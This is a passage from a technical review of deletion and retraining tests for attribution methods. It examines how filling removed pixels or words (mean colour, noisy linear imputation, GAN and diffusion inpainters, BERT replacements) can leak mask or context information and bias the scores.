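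In a deletion test, a fill that closely matches the original is not necessarily a good one, because it may be plausible or may have restored the removed content. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues removed half of each image according to integrated gradients, and FUD's fills reached a PSNR of 34.03 and an SSIM of 0.948. The kept half is identical to the original, so all the error lies in the filled half. If the reference is the original image, the new pixels differ from the ones they replaced by only about 3% of the full brightness range, or 7 levels out of 255.

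This would be harmless if the evaluator already knew that the removed pixels were unimportant, but the test is meant to determine whether they are. For example, an attribution might wrongly rank a dog's ears among the least important features. The evaluator removes them, the inpainter restores them from the surrounding fur, and the classifier's confidence stays high, so the attribution scores well despite its mistake. FUD's class term should work against such a restoration, but high similarity scores don't show that it succeeds.

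Other researchers read the same kind of score the opposite way. Agarwal and Nguyen expect an image without its bird to look different from the original, so they count a low MS-SSIM as evidence of removal. By that standard, their inpainter's 0.707 is better than blur's 0.941, whereas FUD's 0.780 counts as good because it is higher than the 0.48 for zero filling. Researchers who study attacks that reconstruct private images usually take a high PSNR or SSIM as a sign that more information has leaked. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* warns that these scores may not match people's judgments of what a reconstruction reveals.

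### Smoother confidence curves

Zhu and colleagues argue that a reliable test should produce a confidence curve that falls steadily as features disappear. They measure this with Kendall's $\tau$. Take every pair of removal steps and check whether the later step has the lower confidence. If $C$ pairs are in the expected order and $D$ are reversed, then, with no ties among $n$ steps,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

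Nine removal levels give 36 pairs. A curve that falls at every step has $\tau = 1$, and one with 27 pairs in order and 9 reversed has $\tau = 0.5$.

FUD gave smoother curves for all eleven attribution methods on both networks. The average $\tau$ rose from 0.50 to 0.82 on ResNet-50 and from 0.61 to 0.86 on the transformer. Integrated gradients improved from 0.22 to 0.69 on ResNet-50, one of the largest gains.

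A smooth curve can still be incorrect, because $\tau$ measures only the direction of each change. Confidence should also fall fairly steadily under a random ranking, as long as each step removes some evidence. None of the eleven rankings compared is random, so it is unclear from the results whether a smooth curve distinguishes a good attribution from a useless one.

The correct curve sometimes rises. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the cat counts against the label "dog", so an attribution with signed scores should rank it last. A test that removes the least relevant features first then starts with the cat. The probability of "dog" should therefore rise before it falls, and a perfectly monotonic curve would be a sign of error.

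The low values of $\tau$ for zero filling may also have a harmless explanation. Suppose removing the top-ranked pixels lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.01 in one step, and the confidence then varies between 0.008 and 0.012 for the rest of the test. These small changes can move $\tau$ towards zero even though the attribution ranked the important pixels first. The published scores partly fit this explanation, because integrated gradients and its guided variant have the two best deletion scores of the eleven methods and two of the three lowest values of $\tau$ on ResNet-50. The explanation applies only if the zero-filling test removed the most relevant pixels first, and the paper is inconsistent about the order.

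FUD's class term could produce smoothness by itself, because a larger hole lets it change more pixels to lower the classifier's confidence. Confidence would then tend to fall as the mask grows, however the features are ranked. In the experiment on delaying the class term, confidence began to track the share of kept features only after the term was switched on. This suggests that the class term is a cause, but the last traces of noise also disappear during those steps, which makes the image easier to classify.

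### The R-OMS score

Blücher and colleagues took a different approach, using only the output of the model under evaluation. Their R-OMS score, short for "reference out-of-model-scope", works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original image and note its predicted class $\hat{c}$.
2. Divide the image into patches and remove a random set of them.
3. Fill the gaps and run the model again.
4. Record the probability of $\hat{c}$.

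Blücher and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the filled image is reliable. To get one number for a filling rule, they remove patches in random order until none are left and average the area under the curve over many orders. An ordinary deletion test gives the same number for a random ranking, so any benchmark with a random control already includes it.

The "reference" in R-OMS means that the score tracks only the original class. A common alternative uses the model's highest probability for any class, which can be high for the wrong reason. If a diffusion model replaces parts of a dog with a duck, the classifier may be confident about the duck, and a pattern of grey squares may make it confident about a chequerboard. Neither kind of confidence raises R-OMS.

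They compared five fills:

- the dataset's mean colour
- patches from a random training image
- a colour sampled from the image itself, which they call the histogram fill
- the conventional cv2 inpainting algorithm
- a diffusion inpainter

Diffusion had the highest scores on both versions of ResNet-50 that Blücher and colleagues tested. Patches from training images scored poorly, although each patch is a piece of a real photograph. They think the contradiction between the old and new content keeps the model from using what is left of the original.

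They also varied the model and the size and shape of the patches. They summarise the resulting variation in R-OMS as 0.188 for the fill, 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for patch shape. The fill mattered most, but its effect depended on the other choices. Mean colour, the histogram fill and training-image patches scored higher with large patches, while the two inpainters scored higher with small ones because a small gap is easier to fill convincingly.

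But a small gap is also easier to restore. Blücher and colleagues describe R-OMS as tracking how much information about the original the model can still access. Some of that information is in the kept patches, as intended, but some may be in the fill, and information in either place raises the score.

Blücher and colleagues also tested the effect of patch shape. They divided images into about 75 patches each and compared squares, two kinds of segments that partly follow the image's content, and segments that follow whole objects. The object-shaped segments raised the "reliability" scores of the three simpler fills. Blücher and colleagues link this to information leaking through the outline of the removed region, so these higher scores probably reflect incomplete removal. The same segments lowered the scores of both inpainters, which had trouble fitting irregular shapes into their surroundings.

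Picard and colleagues interpret nearly the same observation in the opposite way, counting a large fall in the model's class scores as successful removal. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the fall alone is not enough to tell which one applies.

### Realism to people and to the model

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but one is the standard release and the other was trained with a newer procedure that alters the training images much more heavily. With mean-colour patches, the standard version's confidence in the original class fell quickly. The newer version's confidence often stayed high even when patches covered much of the image, apparently because it had learned to ignore blank patches.

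The images look equally artificial to a person in both cases. Blücher and colleagues conclude that human judgment of filled images is "inherently flawed" because it has no connection to the model. This weakens the general argument against fixed-value masking, since a grey patch may be nearly neutral for one network and disruptive for another. An evaluator can check the effect on a given network by measuring its random-removal curve, though a high curve can also mean incomplete removal.

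The opposite mismatch occurs when a fill looks real to people but not to the model. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tests explanations of a classifier that separates AI-generated images from real photographs. A diffusion model cannot supply a neutral fill here, because its output contains the traces that the classifier detects. An inpainted patch of sky may look flawless and still be strong evidence for "AI-generated". The paper instead fills the region with pixels from a paired source image, which works only when such a pair exists.

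### Scoring a fill that removes nothing

One way to check these measures is to apply them to a useless fill that restores every original pixel. The table gives the scores this fill would get.

| Measure | Score | Verdict on the useless fill |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on masked birds | 92.3% | Worst possible result |
| Detector AUROC | 0.5 | Perfect |
| PSNR and SSIM | Infinite and 1 | Perfect |
| R-OMS | The model's original confidence | Close to perfect |
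| Kendall's $\tau$ | Zero or undefined, as the curve is flat | Failure |

A fill that makes the deletion test meaningless would score well on the detector, the quality measures and R-OMS, but poorly on the bird test and Kendall's $\tau$. However, a fill so disruptive that the classifier could recognise nothing would score well on the bird test, and one that disrupted the model a little more at every step would score well on $\tau$.

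An evaluator needs a target between these extremes, the output that the kept features alone justify. Blücher and colleagues come closest to providing one in their experiment with a vision transformer, which needs no fill because it can leave out the tokens for removed patches. When they removed random patches, the R-OMS curve for diffusion closely matched the curve for dropped tokens. The transformer's internal representations of the kept patches were also similar under the two procedures, so the match goes beyond a single output probability.

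This match is better evidence for diffusion than its high R-OMS score, because if the fill had restored much more than the transformer could infer from the kept patches, its curve should have been above the one for dropped tokens. However, Sridhar and colleagues' results on masking suggest that dropping tokens might itself bias a transformer. Random removal also tends to leave pieces of the object all over the image, whereas removal guided by a good attribution takes out the object's most informative parts together. The match was for one transformer, and an evaluator cannot check it in the same way on a ResNet.

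## How removed information survives the filling

Replacing a feature does not always remove the information it carried. In mask leakage, the shape or position of the removed region indicates the class, even if no original pixel in that region survives. In context leakage, the filling rule reconstructs the missing content from the kept features. Mask leakage is worst with fixed values, and context leakage is mainly a problem with generative infilling.

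### Class information in the mask

An attribution method computes its scores from the whole image, so the top-ranked pixels may trace the outline of the object. If a grey patch covers exactly those pixels, a viewer can still recognise a bird from its silhouette.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses this leak in tests that retrain the model. Hooker and colleagues had already proposed such a test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). As in the retraining tests on text, an attribution scores well if a new network trained without the top-ranked features has low accuracy.

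The analysis uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another and is zero when they are independent. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. If the filled images hold 0.5 bits about two equally common classes, for example, the best possible classifier gets between 75% and 89% of them right. The three terms on the right are:

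- **Feature information**, $I(C; x' \mid M)$: how much the filled image reveals about the class to someone who already knows the mask. This is the quantity the test should measure.
- **Mask information**, $I(C; M)$: how much the mask reveals by itself.
- **The mitigator**, $I(C; M \mid x')$: how much the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image.

If the evaluator fills the gaps with a reserved colour, the filled image shows exactly where the mask is. The mask itself then adds no further information, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information counts towards the result.

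Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A correct attribution marks the object, so the mask covers the left side for one class and the right side for the other. The table gives the calculation for two equally common classes.

| | Grey fill | Background fill that hides the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 bits | 0 bits |
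| Mask information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mitigator | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Class information in the filled image | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Best accuracy after retraining | 100% | 50% |

With the grey fill, a new network can classify every image from the position of the patch. The test then gives a correct attribution the worst possible score, because accuracy does not fall.

If the test removes the least relevant features first, high accuracy counts in the attribution's favor, so class information leaked by the mask can reward a meaningless attribution. Rong and colleagues describe an attribution that removes pixels starting at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. A retrained network could reach perfect accuracy from the position of the gap, although the ranking is unrelated to what the original model used.

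### How much real masks reveal

To measure mask information, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without pixel values. They used eight gradient-based attribution methods and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was highest for a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, at almost 80%. A network of the same design trained on the full images reached about 85%, and guessing would give 10%.

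The attribution explains a particular prediction, so the mask already depends on the original network's answer, which makes such a high figure less surprising. The new network may partly be learning how an explanation for "ship" differs from one for "frog".

In a second experiment, Rong and colleagues tested whether the mask can be recovered from the filled image. They filled the gaps with the dataset's mean colour and trained a small network to label each pixel as original or filled. The network made almost no errors, so the mitigator must be close to zero for this fill.

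The accuracies after retraining fit this account. For the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, accuracy was 74.9% when mean colour replaced the top 10% of the pixels and 75.0% when it replaced the top half. A mask that identifies the class would keep accuracy steady in this way, although redundancy among the pixels could also do so.

### Why retraining makes mask leakage worse

An ordinary deletion test uses a network that has never learned which hole shapes go with which labels. Retraining lets the network learn this from thousands of labelled examples. When the top 90% of the pixels were replaced with the mean colour, the retrained network classified 65% of the images correctly and the original network 11%, which is about the rate of guessing. Mask leakage explains only part of that gap, because retraining also adapts the network to the fill, as it did in Hooker and colleagues' experiment.

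Silhouettes can also affect a network that has not been retrained, because the network may recognise an outline as it would in an intact photograph. Blücher and colleagues suspected this when segments shaped like whole objects raised the scores of their simpler fills. For such a network, however, the formula gives only the information available in the image, not how much of it the network uses.

### Hiding the mask with noisy linear imputation

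Rong and colleagues' remedy is a fill that makes the mask hard to detect. Their noisy linear imputation assumes that each removed pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Each removed pixel gives one equation, which sets the pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights add up to 1, and direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones. Kept neighbours enter the equation as known numbers and removed neighbours as unknowns, so the evaluator solves all the equations together. The evaluator then adds a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, which prevents a network from detecting exact averages.

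ROAD ("remove and debias"), a test that doesn't require retraining, uses this fill. Evaluating one attribution method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

To judge the fills, Rong and colleagues ranked the eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. They repeated the experiment on Food-101, which contains larger photographs of 101 dishes. The GAN column shows results for a trained generator that they tested in an appendix.

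| Test | Mean colour | Noisy linear | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained network | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, retrained network | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, original network | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10 the improvement is large. When mean colour filled the gaps, the SmoothGrad version ranked last among the four methods based on integrated gradients in one removal order and first in the other. With the noisy linear fill, after retraining, both orders ranked the four methods identically. The fill also brought the rankings from original and retrained networks much closer together, which is the main argument for skipping retraining. Their correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 in the opposite order.

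The results on Food-101 are much weaker. Without retraining, as in ROAD, the noisy linear fill reduced the agreement between the two removal orders from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues call this decrease slight and note that the attribution methods' curves lie close together, so small differences can change how the methods rank. Agreement is also an imperfect standard because the two orders test opposite ends of the pixel ranking, and Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

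### The GAN imputation test

The generator in the appendix is GAIN, a GAN for missing data. Its discriminator classifies each value separately as original or filled, so the generator is trained to do something close to hiding the mask. GAIN did this better than noisy linear imputation, and it produced the most natural-looking fills and the masks that were hardest to detect.

A fill can evidently hide the mask well and still distort the test. If mask leakage were the only reason the two removal orders disagree, GAIN should have given the best agreement, but on CIFAR-10 it did clearly worse than the noisy linear fill, and without retraining it was no better than mean colour. Rong and colleagues noticed that GAIN painted new patterns on a dog's body and produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing.

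GAIN is also a weak generator by current standards. In *Missing Data Imputation by Reducing Mutual Information with Rectified Flows*, Yu, Ying and colleagues (2025) compared it with newer methods on CIFAR-10 images with a random 60% of the pixels missing. GAIN scored 12.0 on PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure of similarity to the original, and their own method scored 23.2. They used only 5,000 incomplete training images, so GAIN may do better with more data. Even so, the appendix gives little evidence of how a modern inpainter would perform in the same test.

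### A different explanation for the retraining results

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) attribute ROAR's odd results to something other than the mask's shape. They tested three gradient-based methods on three image datasets, removing the top-ranked 90% of features and retraining. Every method did worse than a random ranking. On CIFAR-10, retrained accuracy was 63% after random removal and between 74% and 84% after attribution-guided removal.

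Their explanation is that removing the highest-scoring features first leaves those with negative scores, which count as evidence for another class. Suppose stripes appear in 100 training photographs, 70 of tigers and 30 of cats. The attributions give the stripes high scores in the tiger photographs and negative scores in the cat photographs, so the test removes the stripes from the tigers and leaves them on the cats. A striped animal was a cat 30% of the time before removal and is always a cat afterwards. Cai and colleagues prove that shared features become more informative in this way under fairly mild conditions.

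This overlaps with mask leakage, because the stripes identify cats only because of what the masks removed from the tigers. The experiments partly separate the two effects. A network that sees only masks cannot use surviving stripes, so the figure of almost 80% shows that the positions alone are informative. However, when Cai and colleagues ranked features by the size of the score and ignored its sign, accuracy after retraining fell about 6% below the result for random removal. Those masks could also trace the object, so mask leakage must have been too weak to make up for the lost features.

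Discarding signs may also affect Rong and colleagues' comparison. Four of their eight attribution methods square the gradients or take their variance, which removes the sign, and this may cause part of the disagreement between the removal orders regardless of the fill. But the attributions stayed the same when the fill changed, so signs alone cannot explain the rise from −0.01 to 0.61.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features and fine-tuning only the network's final layer, which they estimate is 100 times faster than full retraining. With 90% of the features removed, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 31.6% for integrated gradients and 19.1% for a random ranking. This method avoids the problem with negative scores but does not remove mask leakage, and a mask that reveals the class now improves the attribution's score because higher accuracy counts in its favor. Freezing the earlier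 layers probably makes hole shapes harder to learn, but the paper does not include a control experiment with masks alone to measure how much harder.

They also object to changing the fill. Many attribution methods define their scores relative to a baseline value, so evaluating them with a different fill can introduce a bias. A generator also gives the evaluator less control over what goes into the gap. The objection is reasonable, but their own tests fill the gaps with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which gives that method an advantage.

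### Context leakage in a linear model

Hiding the mask does not prevent context leakage, and filling a gap from its surroundings can even cause it. A linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ shows how large the effect can be.

As with fixed fills, replacing $x_i$ with a value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. With an ideal generator, the average of $r_i$ is $\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid x_S]$, so the expected fall is

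$$\Delta_i = w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid x_S]\big)$$

Only the part of the feature that the kept features cannot predict affects the result.

In this example, two normally distributed features each have mean 0, variance 1 and a weight of 1. Both have the value 2 in this input, so the output is 4 if $b = 0$. If their correlation is $\rho$, the expected value of one feature given the other is $2\rho$. The table shows what happens when an evaluator removes one feature and then the other.

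| Fill | Correlation | Fall at the first step | Fall at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | any | 2 | 2 |
| Generator | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Generator | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Generator | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Generator | 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

The total is 4 in every case. Infilling delays the fall until the evaluator has removed both copies of the information.

The delay makes it harder to tell a correct ranking from a wrong one. Suppose the model has weights of 1 and 0, so it uses only the first feature, and its output starts at 2. Removing the second feature leaves the output at 2 under either method. Removing the first lowers it to 0 with mean filling, but only to 1.8 with infilling if the features have a correlation of 0.9. The advantage of the correct ranking therefore shrinks from 2 to 0.2, and an evaluator who draws a single fill might miss it because the draws have a standard deviation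 of 0.44.

Neighbouring pixels are about as strongly correlated as the features in this example. Rong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours in CIFAR-10, so a linear prediction from one neighbour accounts for 79% of a pixel's variance. Context leakage therefore doesn't require a trained generator. Noisy linear imputation averages neighbouring pixels to hide the mask, which also restores much of the information the evaluator removed.

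### Words that the language model can predict

For text, suppose that a language model gives the original word a probability of 0.98. The classifier's output is 0.95 with that word and 0.30 with any other. The average over the fills is

$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.937$$

Removing the word lowers the output by only 0.013, although replacing it with a different word would lower it by 0.65. If $p$ is the probability of the original word and $\bar{f}_{\text{other}}$ is the average output with the other candidates, then

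$$f(x) - \bar{f} = (1-p)\,\big(f(x) - \bar{f}_{\text{other}}\big)$$

The fall can never exceed $1-p$, here 0.02, because both outputs are between 0 and 1.

Pham and colleagues found this effect in input marginalization, which scores a word by averaging over BERT's replacements. In a film review containing the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.979 and "stone" 0.976, and both words scored close to zero. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", BERT gave the three words probabilities of 0.9997, 0.988 and 0.963, and they also scored close to zero. Human annotators had marked words such as "stepping", "stone", "hot" and "air" as important.

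A score can disagree with annotators and still be faithful, so Pham and colleagues also replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random ones. A faithful score should change when the classifier does. The scores of these words stayed close to zero in all three randomised versions. Across the film reviews, 62% of input marginalization scores changed sign after randomisation, compared with 71% of plain deletion scores. The average change in size was 0.31 for input marginalization and 0.46 for deletion.

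Predictable words are common. When Pham and colleagues masked one word at a time, BERT's top guess was the original word in 49% of cases for film reviews, 59% for pairs of sentences and 65% for reading-comprehension passages. When the guess was right, BERT gave it an average probability of between 0.81 and 0.86. They conclude that a correctly guessed word's score can be at most about 0.19.

That limit applies to differences in probability, but input marginalization uses log-odds, so its scores can still be large when the classifier is very confident. If the classifier's output in the example above were 0.999 with the original word instead of 0.95, the log-odds would fall by 3.9. Near-zero scores for predictable words are therefore common but not inevitable. The limit still applies to a deletion test that measures the area under a probability curve.

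Removed information is most likely to survive when a test removes a single word. In "hot air balloons", each word is easy to guess from the other two, but BERT would have much less context if all three were missing. In Pham and colleagues' retraining tests, where BERT replaced at least 10% of the words, at most 1% of the sentences were unchanged.

Excluding the original word from the candidates stops the language model from restoring it, but can bring back the unfamiliar inputs that the model was meant to prevent. In the first example, the average would fall to 0.30 and the word would look important. But the remaining candidates share a probability of only 0.02, so they may not fit the sentence. BERT's next candidate for "hot" was "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001.

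### Snow replaced by snow

Picard and colleagues make the corresponding argument for images. They consider a model that recognises huskies only by the snow in the background. A correct attribution ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes it first. A diffusion inpainter, given the husky and perhaps some remaining snow, fills the gap with more snow. The model's output hardly changes, and the correct attribution gets a poor score. When the test later removes the dog, the inpainter may fill that gap with snow as well, which adds evidence for the class.

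Suppose, for illustration, that the model's output is 0.9 with snow and 0.1 without it, and that 80% of husky photographs have snow. A correct attribution ranks the background first, so the evaluator removes the whole background. An ideal inpainter then paints snow 80% of the time, and the average output is 0.74. A wrong attribution ranks the dog first, and removing the dog leaves the output at 0.9. The correct attribution lowers the output by 0.16 more than the wrong one. If the evaluator used a grey background instead, and the model responded to it as it does to a background without snow, the difference would be 0.8.

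In the early steps of a real test, even the 0.16 difference could disappear. When only a few patches of snow are missing, the surrounding snow is enough to predict the right fill, so the output stays at 0.9 whichever attribution the evaluator is testing.

Picard and colleagues illustrate the argument with a husky whose snowy background the inpainter reconstructs. In another example, the diffusion model rebuilds almost the same image after either of two masks is applied, one removing scattered random pixels and the other following a more regular pattern. The two attributions would therefore get similar deletion scores. These are single examples, so they show how the failure happens but not how often. Picard and colleagues conclude that the fill should not depend on the image, though they allow that better conditional fills may become reliable enough.

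### Why infilling may add no information

Defenders of infilling can reply that the snow was never fully removed. If an inpainter can reconstruct it from the dog and the remaining background, the kept pixels already contained that information. On this view, the fill adds nothing about this photograph and only puts redundant information into a form the model can use.

Information theory supports this reply. Suppose that a filling rule uses only the kept features $x_S$, the mask $M$ and random numbers unrelated to the photograph. Then

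$$I(x'; C) \le I(x_S, M; C)$$

Filling in the removed pixels cannot add information about the class beyond what the kept pixels and the mask contain. A fill colour that appears nowhere else in the images, such as a reserved grey, preserves all of that information, because an observer can recover both the mask and the kept pixels from the filled image. In principle, a newly trained network could therefore learn at least as much from these images as from inpainted ones.

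Rong and colleagues report accuracies that follow this pattern for the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, with the top-ranked 90% of pixels removed.

| Fill | Retrained network | Original network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 65.2% | 10.9% |
| Noisy linear | 60.4% | 24.6% |
| GAN | 59.4% | 25.5% |

The retrained network performed best with the mean-colour fill, while the original network performed worst with it. The other two fills made some of the class information usable by a network trained on ordinary photographs, without adding any overall. The original network may also have improved partly because these fills disrupted its inputs less, and accuracy alone does not separate the two effects.

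### How the choice of mask weakens the reply

In a deletion test, the attribution method selects the region to remove after processing the whole input, including the pixels later removed. The position of the gap can therefore carry information that the kept pixels do not. The reply doesn't account for this because it assumes the evaluator chose the region without looking at the photograph.

Suppose that half of all photographs with a certain kind of sky have a bird in the centre. An attribution method ranks the centre highest in every photograph with a bird and in one-tenth of those without. Among the photographs where the test removes the centre, the share that had a bird is

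$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.91$$

The kept sky alone supports a probability of only 0.5. The rest of the information comes from the decision to remove the centre. An inpainter receives the mask as an input, so it can use that information, for example by following the outline of the hole. The fill then contains information about the photograph that the kept pixels do not. The inequality still holds, but only because its right side includes the mask.

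Research on missing data often avoids this problem by assumption. Yu and colleagues assume that the mask is independent of the data, as when a sensor fails at random. Their method repeatedly refills the gaps to reduce the mutual information between the filled data and the mask. They prove that the best fill in each round samples the missing values conditional on the kept ones, using the distribution of the previous round's filled data. In that setting, a method can therefore both hide the mask and fill conditionally.

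With masks from an attribution method, the goals can conflict. In the bird example, sampling based on the kept sky alone puts a bird in half of the gaps, although 91% of the originals had one. The centres that the test left alone contain no birds, so a network could use the difference to guess where the gaps are. Rong and colleagues make the related point that a filled image and its mask cannot be fully independent if both depend on the class.

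The reply therefore works for random masks, or for regions the evaluator fixed in advance. When the masks come from attributions, the extra information depends on how closely the method's rankings follow the object, so it can differ between the methods being compared.

### What the input loses and what the model used

Much of the disagreement arises because evaluators are asking different questions. Conditional filling addresses how much information the input loses when a feature is removed. If the rest of a photograph makes snow nearly certain, deleting the snow removes little information, and an unchanged output is correct. This suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the remaining features are enough to support the prediction.

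Picard and colleagues want to know which features the model used. The husky model used the snow, whether or not an inpainter could have predicted it. To test this, the evaluator has to change the snow without changing the dog. Replacing the snow with a fixed colour or a patch from an unrelated photograph does this, but it gives the model an unfamiliar input.

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier relies on a small text label that one hospital prints on its scans. If those scans also have a distinctive contrast, a good inpainter can use the contrast to infer the deleted label and paint it back. The deletion test then correctly shows that the label added little information to the scan, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model relies on the label could wrongly conclude that it does not.

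The two fills give more similar results when related features are removed together. In the linear example, removing both features lowers the output by 4 with either fill. Pham and colleagues suggest that input marginalization may be more useful for phrases than for single words. Similarly, an evaluator could remove the whole background instead of a few patches of snow. However, the evaluator must know which features belong together, and the generator supplies more of the content when the gap is larger.

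## What the generator adds of its own

Context leakage would occur even with a perfect generator, because the kept features often predict the removed ones. Real generators also add content that the kept features do not justify. This generator bias comes from the generator's training data, its training task or its design. If $p$ is the true distribution of fills given the kept features, and $q$ is the distribution the generator draws from, the error in the model's average output is

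$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim q}[f(x_S, X)] - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p}[f(x_S, X)]$$

Suppose an evaluator removes a dog's head from a photograph. The head is visible in 70% of real photographs with a body like this one and hidden in the rest. The model's output for "dog" is 0.9 with a head and 0.3 without, so the correct average is 0.72. A generator that paints a head 95% of the time gives an average of 0.87. For an attribution that correctly ranked the head first, the measured drop in the model's output is then 0.15 too small. This error may not cancel when the evaluator compares attribution methods, because each method removes different regions.

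Nobody can compute this bias for photographs, since $p$ is unknown. Most of the evidence comes from image editing, where researchers treat invented content as a defect and try to prevent it.

### Gaps the generator did not learn to fill

When Agarwal and Nguyen had DeepFill-v1 replace the scenery around birds, it painted in feathers and beaks, which shows that the same inpainter can suit one test and distort another. In a most-relevant-first deletion test with a good attribution, the early steps remove the object and leave the scenery. DeepFill then fills the gap from the surrounding scenery, which is close to what it learned to do. An insertion test starts with a few important pixels, and DeepFill has to generate the rest. If it surrounds a piece of wing with more feathers, the probability of "bird" may rise early, and the attribution gets credit for evidence that the inpainter added. Least-relevant-first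 removal has the same problem in its later steps. Agarwal and Nguyen did not report how a classifier responded to the feathered backgrounds, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Removing objects is a different task from completing images. *OSOR* (2026), which proposes an inpainter for object removal, notes that general inpainters learn to complete images. It adds that their results depend on the mask when an object's visual effects extend beyond the masked area. For example, if the mask covers a dog but not its shadow, the inpainter may paint something that could cast the shadow. This can happen in a deletion test because the mask follows the attribution's ranking, which need not place the shadow next to the dog unless the model uses both.

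### Whole objects and familiar outlines

Diffusion inpainters tend to paint complete objects with nothing in front of them. *Tuning-Free Amodal Segmentation via the Occlusion-Free Bias of Inpainting Models* (Lee, Benes and Yeh, 2026) gives the example of a tree that an inpainter painted unobstructed, though it could have placed the tree behind a fence. The paper uses this tendency to find the full outline of a partly hidden object. Its method draws the smallest convex polygon around the visible parts, has an inpainter fill it, and outlines the completed object. Across five datasets, the method was on average 5.3% more accurate than pix2gestalt, a system trained for the task.

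The preference must be fairly strong to be useful in this way, and it appeared in all four inpainters tested. But Lee and colleagues also replaced the scene around the object with blurred colours sampled from the object itself, to encourage completion. A deletion test keeps the real surroundings, which may lead the inpainter to fill the gap with something else. Their results make it plausible that an inpainter will restore a dog's missing head, but don't show how often this would happen in a deletion test.

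The shape of the hole can also affect what an inpainter generates. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two defects of diffusion models. In mask hallucination, the model paints an unrelated object in the hole. In mask-shape bias, it paints something that matches the hole's outline, and sometimes redraws the object that was there.

Mask-shape bias could make mask leakage worse. A grey mask over a bird leaves an ordinary classifier only the outline to recognise, but an inpainter that follows the outline can fill it with a bird's feathers and eyes. In tests that remove the most relevant features first, attributions that trace objects accurately would then score worse.

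Yuan and colleagues train their inpainter to depend less on the outline. During training, they enlarge each mask in one copy and reshape it in another, either by replacing it with its bounding rectangle or by adding a random shape. They then penalise differences between the network's noise predictions:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \lVert \epsilon_O - \epsilon_D \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_O - \epsilon_R \rVert^2$$

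Here $\epsilon_O$, $\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_R$ are the predictions for the original, enlarged and reshaped masks. On 300 images, each paired with a reference picture of the scene without the object, the method scored 29.69 on PSNR, compared with 29.09 for LaMa, an older inpainter, and 28.53 for the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). LaMa did better on SSIM, with 0.884 against 0.867. Neither metric measures how often a model invents objects, so the evidence that the method fixes the two defects comes mainly from example pictures.

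An evaluator could try a similar remedy without retraining by giving the inpainter a larger rectangular hole and then pasting the kept pixels back. This would hide the original outline from the inpainter, but it would also hide the kept pixels nearest the gap, so the old and new content might not fit together.

### Training data that differ from the tested model's

Agarwal and Nguyen paired each classifier with a DeepFill model trained on the same dataset, either ImageNet or the scene dataset Places365. The fill is therefore less likely to contain things absent from the classifier's training data, but the two models may also learn the same coincidences, such as snow around huskies.

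General-purpose generators have the opposite problem, as they may be unable to draw some of the classifier's classes. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, to repaint the region an attribution ranks highest. The prompt is the name of the classifier's second choice, and the attribution gets credit if the prediction changes to that class. Stable Diffusion cannot draw some of ImageNet's fine-grained classes, so an attribution could fail for that reason alone, for example when the second choice is a particular breed of dog. To avoid this, the test uses only images whose second choice Stable Diffusion can draw, and the results therefore cover only part of the dataset.

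The generator limits the test in two other ways. Stable Diffusion has trouble repainting scattered single pixels, so Cohen and colleagues pool the attribution scores into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They also stop after repainting half the image, because with larger holes the generator often changes the prediction by adding another object. Such a change is weak evidence about the pixels that the attribution selected.

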